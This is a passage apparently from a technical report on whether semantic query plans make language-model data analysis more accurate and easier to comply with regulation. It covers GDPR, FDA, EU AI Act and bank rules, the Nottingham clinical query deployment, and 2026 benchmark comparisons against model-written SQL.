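The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Under its purpose limitation principle, an organisation can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one, although research and statistics have more latitude. The organisation must also be able to show that it complies.

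Purpose is the harder of these for software to check. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a list of patients treated for depression who also work at the hospital. Each filter might be permitted, and the executor would return an accurate list. But the hospital collected those diagnoses to treat people, and the plan records what the manager wanted to see but not why. A designer could add a field for the purpose, but the software couldn't tell whether the manager had filled it in honestly.

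### Drug manufacture

In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 has governed electronic records in drug manufacture since 1997. It applies to records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require a company to keep. For example, a manufacturer might count last year's temperature-excursion deviations for the annual product review that the FDA requires. If the company keeps that review electronically, Part 11 applies.

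The company then has to validate its system by showing that it is accurate, reliable and consistent in its intended use. It must limit access to authorised people, control changes to the system's documentation, and be able to give inspectors complete copies of the records. It also needs a time-stamped audit trail that shows who created, changed or deleted a record and preserves the earlier entries. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of these provisions, including validation and audit trails, but they remain in the rules.

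Part 11's audit trail covers changes to records, so a question that only reads the database adds nothing to the trail. HIPAA's duty to record activity also covers reading, because looking at a patient's record is an activity. But once the manufacturer saves the count in its annual review, the count is part of a record that Part 11 protects.

Plans help most with validation. A company can test the compiler and each definition before anyone relies on them, and again after every change, but it can't have tested a query that a model has just written. Testing the model on a few hundred sample questions gives a success rate but doesn't show that a particular query is right. The same limit applies to the model's choice of plan. Replay helps answer the inspector's later questions, provided the company has kept the data and software versions that Bray and colleagues list.

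Europe's proposed rules are stricter about the model itself. Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission has closed its consultation on the draft, *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which also covered revisions to the guidelines on documentation and computerised systems. According to the draft's central passage, quoted by ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineers, the annex covers models that always give the same output for the same input. Models that might not do so "should not be used in critical GMP applications". *Good manufacturing practice*, a European Medicines Agency (EMA) page about a workshop on the draft, confirms that this restriction includes generative AI and language models.

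The draft treats a use as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other cases, a company could use a language model as long as a qualified person is responsible for checking the output.

Annex 22 was not final in late 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the trade press still described it as a draft in November (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*). The ban may also soften. According to EMA, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. At its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough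 for some critical decisions.

It is unclear whether a plan system would be acceptable under the draft, because the compiler gives the same output for the same plan, but the language model may not give the same plan for the same question. A manufacturer could argue that the model only drafts a request, which a qualified employee reads and accepts before the executor runs it. That argument is stronger if the employee actually reads the plan. An inspector could reply that the application includes everything from the question to the number, especially if the number helps decide whether to release a batch of medicine. The sentence that ISPE quotes doesn't settle the question, so a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that a deterministic compiler makes the whole system acceptable.

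### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their working life, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system is running. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not specify exactly what the log must contain.

Whether this applies depends on the use. The Act's high-risk uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy, pricing an individual's life or health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. A tool that shows a manager how many policies an insurance agent sold would normally fall outside them. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that the Act also refers to EU medical device law, so AI used as a safety component of a device can count as high-risk. In 2026 the Commission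 consulted on draft guidelines with examples showing the limits of the high-risk category.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. At EMA's June 2026 meeting, officials were still waiting for the final text before working out what it would mean for medicines.

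A plan system can easily produce a useful log by saving the question, the plan, the software versions and a digest of the result. A system that runs model-written SQL can save the SQL instead. In both cases the log may be sensitive. For example, an entry showing that a count of HIV patients aged 47 on one ward returned 1 reveals a diagnosis. The organisation therefore has to protect the log as carefully as the database, and data minimisation is a reason to keep it no longer than necessary.

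### Bank models

US bank regulators have long published guidance on "model risk", the danger that a faulty or misused model will lead to losses or bad decisions. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April to replace their guidance from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. However, they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

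Most of a semantic-plan system falls outside this guidance. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it, so a compiler that adds up loan balances is not a model. The language model is also excluded, because a footnote leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance could still cover part of the system, depending on how its terms are defined. If "expected loss" comes from a statistical forecast, that forecast is a model however the user asks for it.

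The guidance would still not cover the language model if it wrote SQL instead of a plan, so the choice of design makes little difference here. Despite the footnote, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI tools remain subject to the general expectations for how a bank manages risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said in the bulletin accompanying the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

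The OCC, which supervises national banks, followed this on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. Under the framework, how strong a bank's controls should be depends on the harm a failure could cause, and little on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a read-only question about branch costs needs less control than one whose answer decides a customer's loan, no matter who or what writes the query.

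Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, a bank may document what a system is for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review its work, all before the bank starts using it. A semantic plan language fits this well because its list of operations and definitions already covers several of these points. But Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks.

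State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September. None of this guidance covers insurers, because they answer to state insurance regulators.

### What a plan system leaves undone

A plan system helps with part of each of these demands:

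| Demand | What a plan system contributes | What the organisation still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit personal data to what is necessary (HIPAA, GDPR) | A list of permitted fields and measures, with counts in place of records where a count is enough | Decide what each group of staff needs |
| Use data only for compatible purposes (GDPR) | Little, unless the definitions differ by role | Establish why the user wants the data |
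| Record and review activity (HIPAA, AI Act) | A short, readable record of each request | Protect the log and have someone examine it |
| Validate the system (Part 11) | A compiler and definitions that people can test in advance | Test how the model interprets questions |
| Same output for the same input (draft Annex 22) | A fixed result for an accepted plan, on the same data and versions | Deal with variation between the question and the plan |
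| Set limits on data and actions (OCC's framework) | A plan language with no operation for changing data | Name an owner and decide when a person must review the answer |

Some requirements apply however the query is written. If a company receives patient information while working for a US hospital, HIPAA generally requires a contract between them that sets out how the company will protect that information. A plan system can keep the database away from the company that runs the model, but a nurse can still type "How many appointments has Mary Smith missed?", which sends a patient's name to the model.

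A person must also take responsibility for each approval, which neither a model nor a compiler can do. When a quality manager signs a report electronically under Part 11, the record must show the manager's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

The provider of a language model may replace it with a version that interprets "active patient" differently, even though the hospital's definitions have not changed. The compiler would still pass all its old tests, so the organisation also needs a set of real questions with known plans to run again after each update.

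### A chat window in Nottingham

NHS Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, which plans local public health services, has tried a plan system on real patient records. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat window inside eHealthScope, the software local staff already used to study groups of patients. A pharmacist might ask for the "number of patients on semaglutide" to check spending. A practice manager asked for patients aged 75 or older who take at least 15 medicines and have not had a structured medication review.

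Clinicians usually depend on data analysts to answer such questions because the records use thousands of medical codes. The Nottingham analysts had already grouped these codes into 16,452 "concepts". The concept for type 2 diabetes contains more than 160 codes, including one for a history of the disease and one for uncontrolled diabetes. Another concept covers patients who received semaglutide (sold as Ozempic) in the past three months.

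If a user asks for patients with type 2 diabetes who take Ozempic, the model writes a logical expression such as:

```
Diabetes type II  AND  Semaglutide - last 3 months
```

The expression names no table or medical code. The host software looks up each concept and compiles the expression to SQL, which would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT pat_id FROM Conditions
WHERE code IN (44054006, 472969004, ...)
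INTERSECT
SELECT pat_id FROM Medications
WHERE code IN (777514008, ...)
  AND date >= DATE_SUB(NOW, 3M);
```

`INTERSECT` keeps only the patients who appear in both lists. A doctor who can't check the SQL can still read the logical expression and see whether it has the right disease and drug. Boyle and colleagues chose this form because such a query is hard to write but easy to check.

Finding the right concepts is the difficult part. A search for "diabetes" returns 407 of them. In the fuller version of the system, the main agent writes the expression and passes each search to a second agent, which returns a short list of results and explains its choices. The second agent can also consult an outside collection of medical vocabularies with over 10 million codes, which links brand names such as Ozempic to the names of the drugs they contain.

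### Keeping the records away from the model

The model runs on a cloud service, and a firewall separates it from the patient records. Its tools let it search concept names, submit an expression and create a link to the results. When it submits an expression, the software sends nothing back about the patients, not even a count. The user opens the link in eHealthScope to see the answer.

The user's own permissions determine what they see when they open the link. Boyle and colleagues write that the query runs with those permissions at that point, although they also describe the host software running the SQL and saving the group of patients beforehand. Either way, the model can't give a receptionist access to records that only a doctor may see.

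They call this a structural guarantee of privacy and consider it stronger than the usual arrangement, in which a hospital sends data to a cloud service that complies with privacy law. That description is fair for the contents of the database, because the provider can't lose or misuse records it never receives, and an instruction hidden in a patient's notes can't reach the model. The guarantee doesn't cover what staff type into the chat.

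It also doesn't depend on plans, because model-written SQL could run behind the same firewall. Using a logical expression instead lets clinical staff read the request and prevents the model from choosing its own joins or codes.

The isolation has the same drawback as other fixed plans. The model can't detect that a result is empty, so the user has to notice and ask again.

### How well it worked

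From 26 June 2025 to 13 February 2026, 128 staff from 15 healthcare practices had 354 chats with the system. The practices covered 148,319 patients. Technology staff, including data analysts, used it most, so much of the use came from people who were already good at querying data.

Boyle and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the patients the system found with those a reference query found. If 100 patients should be on a list and the system returns 80, of whom 60 belong there, its recall is 60% (the share of the right patients that it found) and its precision is 75% (the share of the patients it returned who are right). The F1 score combines the two into one number, which is 0.67 in this example and would be 1 for a perfect list.

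They used three sets of questions: 39 adapted from research on patient groups, 100 that each named a brand of medicine, and 82 real requests from staff. They asked each question in a fresh chat, and for two of the sets they also asked all the questions one after another in a single chat. The average F1 scores were:

| Questions | Main agent alone | With the search agent | With the search agent and outside vocabularies |
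|---|---|---|---|
| Research, separate chats | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Research, one long chat | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Medicine brands, separate chats | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Staff requests, separate chats | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Staff requests, one long chat | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In long chats, when the main agent does its own searches, hundreds of irrelevant concepts build up in the conversation, and its accuracy on staff requests falls from 0.66 to 0.12. With a separate search agent that starts afresh each time, accuracy stays high and rises slightly. Boyle and colleagues suggest that earlier questions provide helpful context. Few real conversations contain 82 questions, so a typical user would probably have seen a smaller drop.

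Even the best scores leave a lot of errors. An average of 0.75 can mix perfect lists with complete misses, so it doesn't mean that three answers in four were right. Average recall in that test was 0.76, so the system missed, on average, about a quarter of the patients it should have found. That might be tolerable for a rough estimate of demand, but if the list is meant to identify people who need a medication review, some of them could never get one.

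The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model from 2025, with its extended reasoning switched off because it slowed the answers without improving them. A stronger model would probably choose concepts better. The tests didn't have the same model write SQL for comparison, so they can't show whether the logical expressions made the answers more or less accurate.

### PERT and pertuzumab

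Users rated only 47 of the 354 chats, and 29 of those ratings were positive. In 230 chats they opened the link to the results. Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign that users thought the answer might be right, and conclude that most queries matched the user's intent acceptably. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because users have to open the link to see the answer, and half of those who gave a negative rating had opened it.

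Many complaints were not about queries. Six came from people who wanted to add or edit a user account, check permissions or speak to a human, none of which the system supported. Of the 237 conversations up to 26 November, only 82 opened with a clear question about patients.

One complaint, though, was about a request that the system executed but answered wrongly. A pharmacist asked how many patients had a prescription for PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy), a treatment for people who can't digest food properly. The system counted patients taking pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug. This may have happened because the concept search matches strings of letters, and "pertuzumab" begins with "pert".

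Every safeguard worked as designed. Pertuzumab was a real concept, the expression was valid, the SQL matched the expression, and no patient data reached the model. A pharmacist was well placed to notice that the drug was wrong, but a finance manager with the same question might have accepted the number. Boyle and colleagues did not test how often users notice such mistakes.

In another case, a data analyst asked how common personality disorders were among people aged 15 and over in different areas. The agent failed to find a concept for that age group, wrongly assumed there wasn't one, and gave an approximate answer. A refusal would have been more useful to an analyst who needed the exact age range, and would have shown where the search had gone wrong.

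### Questions about time

The research questions came from a published set of 108, which Boyle and colleagues cut to 39. They dropped near-duplicates and questions that used specific medical codes, and removed anything to do with time from the rest. In eHealthScope, a query can use dates only if an analyst has already built them into a concept, as with "Semaglutide - last 3 months".

The scores on these 39 questions therefore don't measure how the system handles the order of events, which matters a great deal in medicine. The staff requests did not go through the same editing, and some users asked about time. One doctor wanted a list of new diagnoses of high blood pressure in the past 12 months. The system can answer that if a suitable concept exists. If a doctor asks which patients started semaglutide after a heart attack and no concept covers that sequence, an analyst has to write one first.

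## Do plans give more correct answers than model-written queries?

In four experiments published in 2026, researchers gave the same questions to a system that uses plans or approved programs and to a model that writes its own query or program. The first approach did better every time, but the size of its lead varied greatly.

| Questions | Correct with plans | Correct with model-written code |
|---|---|---|
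| 1,200 requests to an imaginary trading company | 25.67% | 22.25% |
| 38 questions about an insurer, three runs each | 37 right on every run | 21 right on every run |
| 300 data-processing tasks, three runs each | 278 | 202 with GPT-4.1, 187 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 11 questions about manufacturing quality, repeated | 110 of 110 runs | 0 of 330 runs |

Much of this spread arises because the tests differ in what information the competing model had, how well the questions suited the plan language, and what counted as correct.

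### The same model in two tests

The trading-company and insurance experiments both used GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it was the fastest and most affordable model the company sold.

Teixeira generated his requests from templates, half in English and half in Brazilian Portuguese. The requests include 200 from longer conversations and 200 adversarial ones. He ran each request once under four designs: guarded SQL, typed tools, semantic plans, and a version of the semantic-plan design that can ask for clarification and keeps a structured record of the conversation.

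| Design | Correct | Unsafe or invalid | False refusals | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded SQL | 22.25% | 31.00% | 21.42% | $0.00092 |
| Tools | 22.58% | 62.25% | 1.83% | $0.00093 |
| Plans | 25.67% | 60.58% | 1.58% | $0.00051 |
| Plans with clarification | 24.25% | 64.08% | 0.17% | $0.00047 |

Plans answered 41 more of the 1,200 requests correctly than guarded SQL did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.85 to 4.98 percentage points), but nearly all of it comes from the English requests, where plans scored 31.00% and guarded SQL 24.67%. In Portuguese the scores were 20.33% and 19.83%. Teixeira treats the split by language as exploratory because he had not planned it as a main comparison.

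The extra features in the fourth design did not help. On 84 ambiguous requests, that design correctly decided whether to ask for clarification 8.33% of the time, compared with 27.38% for ordinary plans. Guarded SQL never did so, but it kept track of longer conversations slightly better than either plan design.

An outcome can count as correct without giving a right figure. The plan design answered only 194 requests, but 308 of its outcomes counted as correct, so at least 114 of those must have been something other than answers, such as refusals of requests it was supposed to refuse.

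Ai found a far larger gap with the same model. His plan system answered 37 of the 38 insurance questions correctly on all three runs. Direct SQL did so for 21, all of which were among the plan system's 37, and got another ten right on only some runs. In Teixeira's test, by contrast, guarded SQL was almost as consistent as plans. He ran 150 requests three times each, and guarded SQL was either right every time or wrong every time on 98.00% of them, compared with 98.67% for plans.

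The SQL-writing model had different information in each experiment. Teixeira gave it the relevant metric definitions and a description of the data. Ai gave it only the table definitions, while his plan system had access to the whole semantic model. The experiments also differed in how well the software behind the plans worked.

### What "unsafe or invalid" counts

Plans had a 60.58% rate of "unsafe or invalid" outcomes, which matches the share of their requests that ended in an error (727 of 1,200). For guarded SQL, 372 of 1,200 requests, or 31.00%, ended in an error. Teixeira records an error when the model's output breaks the required format or names something missing from the catalogue, when a guard rejects the request, or when the request fails during execution. The user receives no data in any of these cases. The rate therefore mainly measures how often a design failed, and it doesn't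 show that plans exposed more data or did more damage.

The four designs produced 2,615 errors between them:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| The request failed during execution | 1,402 |
| The output broke the required format | 845 |
| A guard rejected the request | 287 |
| The output named something not in the catalogue | 65 |
| Invalid configuration or contract | 16 |

Teixeira does not break these error types down by design. But guarded SQL had only 372 errors of any type, so at least 1,030 of the execution failures must have happened in the other three designs, where the model does not write the SQL. Those requests failed during execution, the part of the system that is supposed to be dependable.

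That suggests the executor was weak or did not support everything its own request format allowed. A better executor might have returned answers in place of many of these errors, though not necessarily correct answers. The experiment is a fair test of the four designs as Teixeira built them, but a poor guide to how well plans can work.

The limit on the model's output may also have caused some errors. Teixeira allowed 1,200 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, such a limit includes the model's hidden reasoning, so a response can end before any visible text is written. OpenAI advises developers to start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens. A plan that stops before its last bracket is not valid JSON, so the software has to reject it.

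However, the 1,200-token limit can't explain all the format failures. The experiment, including the repeat runs, used about 1.54 million output tokens for 6,000 requests, an average of 257 each. If all 1,051 format failures in those runs had reached the limit, the other requests would have averaged fewer than 60 tokens, which is very little for reasoning and a complete plan or query.

Small formatting faults can change which design looks best. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that submits its final SQL inside a JSON object. When the SQL was long, the model Qwen3.5-27B often left off the object's closing brace. The software rejected the submission, and the model repeated it until it had used up its 20 tool calls. As a result, designs in which the model looked up table names and wrote the whole query initially looked worse than one that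 gave it a compiler. When the researchers changed the software to supply missing braces, the order reversed.

Teixeira's plan format has many more fields than his SQL format, which needs only a query or a refusal. More fields give a model more chances to produce a plan that the software will reject, even when it has interpreted the question correctly. His experiment doesn't show how many rejected plans expressed the right request.

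### 38 questions or 44

The insurance benchmark contains 44 questions, and Ai left six of them out of his main comparison. Two had reference queries that could count rows more than once. Two others relied on division that works differently in SQLite, the database he used, and one needed a date function that SQLite lacks. The sixth involved a dispute about whether an answer could include extra columns. These are reasonable grounds, but Ai excluded the questions after seeing the systems' output.

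He therefore also reports the results for all 44 questions, counting every missing answer as a failure. The plan system answered 38 correctly on all three runs and direct SQL answered 22, which narrows the lead from 42 percentage points to 36. The larger set also includes one question that direct SQL got right on all three runs and the plan system did not. Some of its questions have faulty reference answers, so it is not a clean measure of accuracy, but it shows that the exclusions did not create the lead.

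Marking is another possible source of error. When a result did not exactly match the reference, another model, GPT-4o, usually decided whether it was acceptable. The main comparison allowed answers with extra columns. Rejecting them lowers direct SQL from 21 reliably answered questions to 18 and leaves the plan system at 37. Accepting the seven direct-SQL runs that GPT-4o thought were right only by coincidence instead raises direct SQL from 21 to 22. The gap remains large in both cases.

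The bigger weakness is that Ai developed the system on these same questions and has not tested the finished version on a fresh set. A score of 37 out of 38 shows that someone can build a plan system that reliably handles a known set of difficult questions, but not how well the system would handle new ones.

Plans stayed accurate when other models wrote them. GPT-5.4 was right on every run for 36 of the 38 questions, and Gemini-3.6-Flash for 35. Ai did not have those models write SQL directly, so it is unclear whether plans would have as large a lead over direct SQL with them.

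### A column named `count`

In the PlanCompiler experiment, a small 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, chose and arranged the steps, and software assembled the program. Two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote free-form Python from the same task descriptions. A typical task was to read a file, filter and sort its rows, and save the result. The models had no chance to correct mistakes, and a design passed a task only if all three of its runs met every condition.

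The tasks fall into six groups of 50. PlanCompiler did best in five of them, with perfect scores on the two groups whose tasks have the fewest steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the remaining group, in which programs store data in a database and read it back, by 45 to 42.

PlanCompiler leads partly because its counting step automatically gives the column the required name, `count`. GPT-4.1's programs often used another name, such as `frequency` or `total`, and failed.

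The developer estimates that this accounts for about 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures, or roughly 44 tasks. PlanCompiler lost 13 tasks because of the same column name in its raw-SQL step. If the test had accepted any column name, and these programs had no other faults, PlanCompiler would have scored about 291 and GPT-4.1 about 246. The gap would have shrunk from 76 tasks to about 45, so roughly two-fifths of the original gap came from the column name.

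A wrong name is a serious error if another program reads the file and requires the name `count`, because that program will fail. A manager who opens the file in a spreadsheet will still understand `total`.

Many of GPT-4.1's other failures came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as using outdated functions from a database library or importing modules that do not exist. Such mistakes usually stop a program with an error message, which a coding agent could use to fix the code. The experiment measured how often a program works the first time, so it underrates a system that can run and repair its code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often failed by doing too much, such as adding checks that rejected the test data.

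The tasks also suited PlanCompiler because its developer wrote them to fit its library of steps. None required combining two tables, which PlanCompiler can't do. It would have scored zero on such a task, while the other models could have tried it. Its 278 successes therefore reflect its performance only on the kinds of tasks it supports.

The evidence for plans is stronger on cost. Planning all 300 tasks three times cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cheap model can do well when it only has to choose from a list of preprogrammed steps.

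### No exact answers in 330 runs

Bray and colleagues tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on invented manufacturing records. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models acted as agents that could use up to eight tool calls to inspect the data, write, run and revise SQL, and choose a final query. The competing system used Qwen3-8B only to interpret the question. A fixed rule then selected a program that people had already reviewed.

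The 11 questions included counts, rankings with ties, rates, and sites with no deviations. Each system answered every question five times from ordinary English and five times from a request whose meaning Bray and colleagues had already settled.

The marking was much stricter than in the other experiments. A query had to return the right number and the right supporting records, with each record's role correctly labelled. It had to do this on the original data and on four altered versions, which included cases such as an empty group or a zero denominator. None of the agents' 330 runs met this standard.

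But strictness explains little of that result. The researchers' software recorded 220 runs as rejected, another 55 ran out of tool calls, and 55 produced a final query. Even on the original data, only five of those queries returned the right number. All five came from Ministral-3-8B on the easiest question, which asked how many deviations there were (17). The query found the right records but labelled them wrongly, and it returned nothing instead of zero when no records qualified.

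When Bray and colleagues supplied the settled meaning, the agents produced 45 final queries instead of 10, but still none passed, so misunderstanding was not the main problem either. Because these small models failed so badly on a simple count, the agent procedure itself may have caused as much difficulty as the analysis.

The 110 successes on the other side are also less impressive than they look. In 55 of those runs, no model was involved, and the software ran a reviewed program on the kind of request it was written for. The other 55 runs were 11 questions asked five times each at temperature zero, and every question had a matching program. These runs show that an 8-billion-parameter model can match 11 questions to the right programs. Real users would ask many more questions, including some that no program covers.

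We can't infer much about frontier models from these results. Khoeurn and colleagues tested models of different strengths with the same agent on the same 135 database tasks. When the agent could look up table and column names before writing SQL, it succeeded on 88.4% of the tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, and 20.7% with Qwen3.5-9B. Bray and colleagues say that a larger model, other prompts or a bigger budget might do better. Their experiment is useful to an organisation choosing between designs for a small model on its own computers, but one that can use a frontier model would need a new test.

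### Does a stronger model need plans more or less?

A stronger model should write better queries, which would leave less for plans to improve, but it should also write better plans. In one experiment, the improvement in plans was larger. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared queries with plans for analysing computer programs, using questions such as which methods in a piece of software are public. The models either wrote the query in a specialised language called CPGQL or wrote a plan by filling in a JSON form, which software converted into CPGQL. Each model attempted 20 tasks three times.

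| Model | Correct when it wrote the query | Correct when it filled in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The two large models gained 15 and 25 percentage points from the form, while the small ones gained only 3 to 5. Both large models filled in the form validly every time. The small models produced no usable result in 35% and 47% of their runs, even with up to three attempts.

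This trend may not hold for today's best models or for SQL. All four models are well behind the frontier, and they probably saw little CPGQL, a niche language, in training. SQL is far more common, so a model has less to gain from avoiding it. Narasimhan's software could also translate every task in the test, which again gave the forms an advantage they would not always have in practice.

Khoeurn and colleagues found the opposite with a stronger model and real SQL. They took Kim and colleagues' agent, which consults a compiler but writes the final query itself, and replaced the compiler with a simple lookup of the physical table and column for each business term. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose from 80.0% to 88.4% on SQLite databases and from 64.8% to 83.1% on Google's BigQuery. Across three models and several versions of the databases, the lookup did better than the compiler in all eight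 comparisons, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

The model wrote the final query in both versions, so this comparison does not test a pure plan system. It does show that an incomplete compiler can hinder a strong model. The compiler could join only directly linked tables, and it failed on 67 of the 436 metrics defined for BigQuery. In one task, it silently dropped a filter because no declared join connected the tables. The agent used up calls on partial results and then still had to write the query itself.

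The experiments support plans most clearly when the definitions are good, the compiler covers the questions, and the model can follow the format. Ai's system met all three conditions on his benchmark. Teixeira's executor failed too often for his plans to show much benefit, and Narasimhan's small models frequently failed to complete the form.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A single accuracy score counts wrong and missing answers as the same failure, although wrong answers are usually more harmful. The table separates them for Ai's and Narasimhan's experiments. Ai's figures are for 114 runs and Narasimhan's for 60 runs per row.

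| Test | Right | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, model writes SQL | 78 | 36 | 0 |
| Insurance, plans | 113 | 0 | 1 |
| Code analysis, Qwen 72B writes the query | 26 | 33 | 1 |
| Code analysis, Qwen 72B fills in the form | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Code analysis, Qwen 7B writes the query | 19 | 41 | 0 |
| Code analysis, Qwen 7B fills in the form | 21 | 18 | 21 |

The 36 wrong answers in the first row are 29 that were clearly wrong and the seven that apparently matched only by coincidence. In Narasimhan's test, potentially useful results also counted as wrong if their content differed from the reference, for example by including an extra column.

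For Qwen 7B, the form raised accuracy only slightly, from 31.7% to 35.0%, or two more right answers in 60 runs. But it cut wrong answers from 41 to 18, a difference that a company comparing only accuracy would miss. In most of the runs where a query would have returned a wrong answer, the software rejected the form instead.

The benefit of switching from queries to forms depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm, the total harm for Qwen 7B is 41*k* when it writes the query and 18*k* + 21 when it fills in the form. The form does less harm if *k* is greater than 21/23, or about 0.9, so it is the better choice whenever a wrong answer is at least as harmful as no answer.

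Teixeira's false-refusal rates are misleading on their own because requests can also go unanswered when the system produces an error. Guarded SQL wrongly refused 257 requests and plans only 19, but plans produced 727 errors and guarded SQL 372. Together, that makes 746 unanswered requests for plans and 629 for guarded SQL. Some of the errors occurred on requests that the system should have declined, so these totals overstate the number of users who should have received an answer but didn't. Still, plans clearly did not reduce that number.

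Guarded SQL answered 292 requests and plans answered 194, but Teixeira's published totals do not separate right answers from wrong ones. A company that worries mainly about false figures therefore can't tell from his experiment which design would serve it better.

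## Does the gain come from the restriction or from the definitions behind it?

In Ai's insurance experiment, only the plan system had the written definitions of measures and roles. Its large lead over the model that wrote SQL could therefore come from the ban on writing SQL, from the definitions, or from both. Ai acknowledges this and does not attribute the lead to the compiler alone.

Definitions are useful whether the model writes structured plans or code. An insurer that has written them down can paste them into a prompt and let the model write SQL. If that produces most of the gain, the insurer has much less reason to build a compiler.

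### An experiment to separate them

Two things vary, so there are four possible systems:

| | Model writes the SQL | Model fills in a form and software writes the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | Ordinary text-to-SQL | A form that asks for tables, joins and conditions |
| Business definitions as well | Text-to-SQL with definitions | A semantic plan |

Ai compared the top-left system with the bottom-right one. A test that isolates the restriction would compare the two systems in the bottom row, giving the same model the same definitions and varying only whether it may write SQL. Ai's plan system could retry or decline a question and his SQL writer could do neither, so this test would need to give both systems the same number of attempts and the same option to decline. It should also include questions that the plan language can't express, or it would miss the restriction's main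 drawback.

Teixeira's trading-company experiment came close to answering this question, because he gave the SQL-writing model the relevant metric definitions too. Plans did slightly better, but his executor failed too often for that result to be conclusive.

In the top row, the form has no business definitions behind it. *SQLStructEval* tests this case, as does Narasimhan's code-analysis test. Large models did better with forms in Narasimhan's test, so a form can help by itself, at least when the alternative is a niche query language.

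### Definitions without a restriction

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the left-hand column. They asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Each model wrote one SQL query per question, with no tools and no second attempt. One condition provided only the table definitions, and the other added a text file of about 9,000 characters, written by an analyst who knew the data. One reference query was too heavy to run, which left 99 questions.

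| Model | Correct with table definitions only | Correct with the file as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The file raised every model's score by 17 to 23 points, and the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-5.4, it turned 27 wrong answers into right ones but also turned four right answers into wrong ones.

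Many of the corrections involved facts that no model could have inferred from the column names. The inventory table records the stock of each product in each shop on every day. Without this information, a model may add up all the days and report about a thousand times the real stock. The file includes an instruction to use the latest day. It also gives the data's end date, 31 December 2009, so a question about "last quarter" should not return an empty result.

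People need this information too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite the original BIRD study, in which a short hint with each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89% and that of human experts by almost the same amount, from 72.37% to 92.96%. They also cite a study closer to regulated work, with 60 questions about drug safety at the pharmaceutical company Bayer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 8.3% to 78.3% when it received a document explaining the business context.

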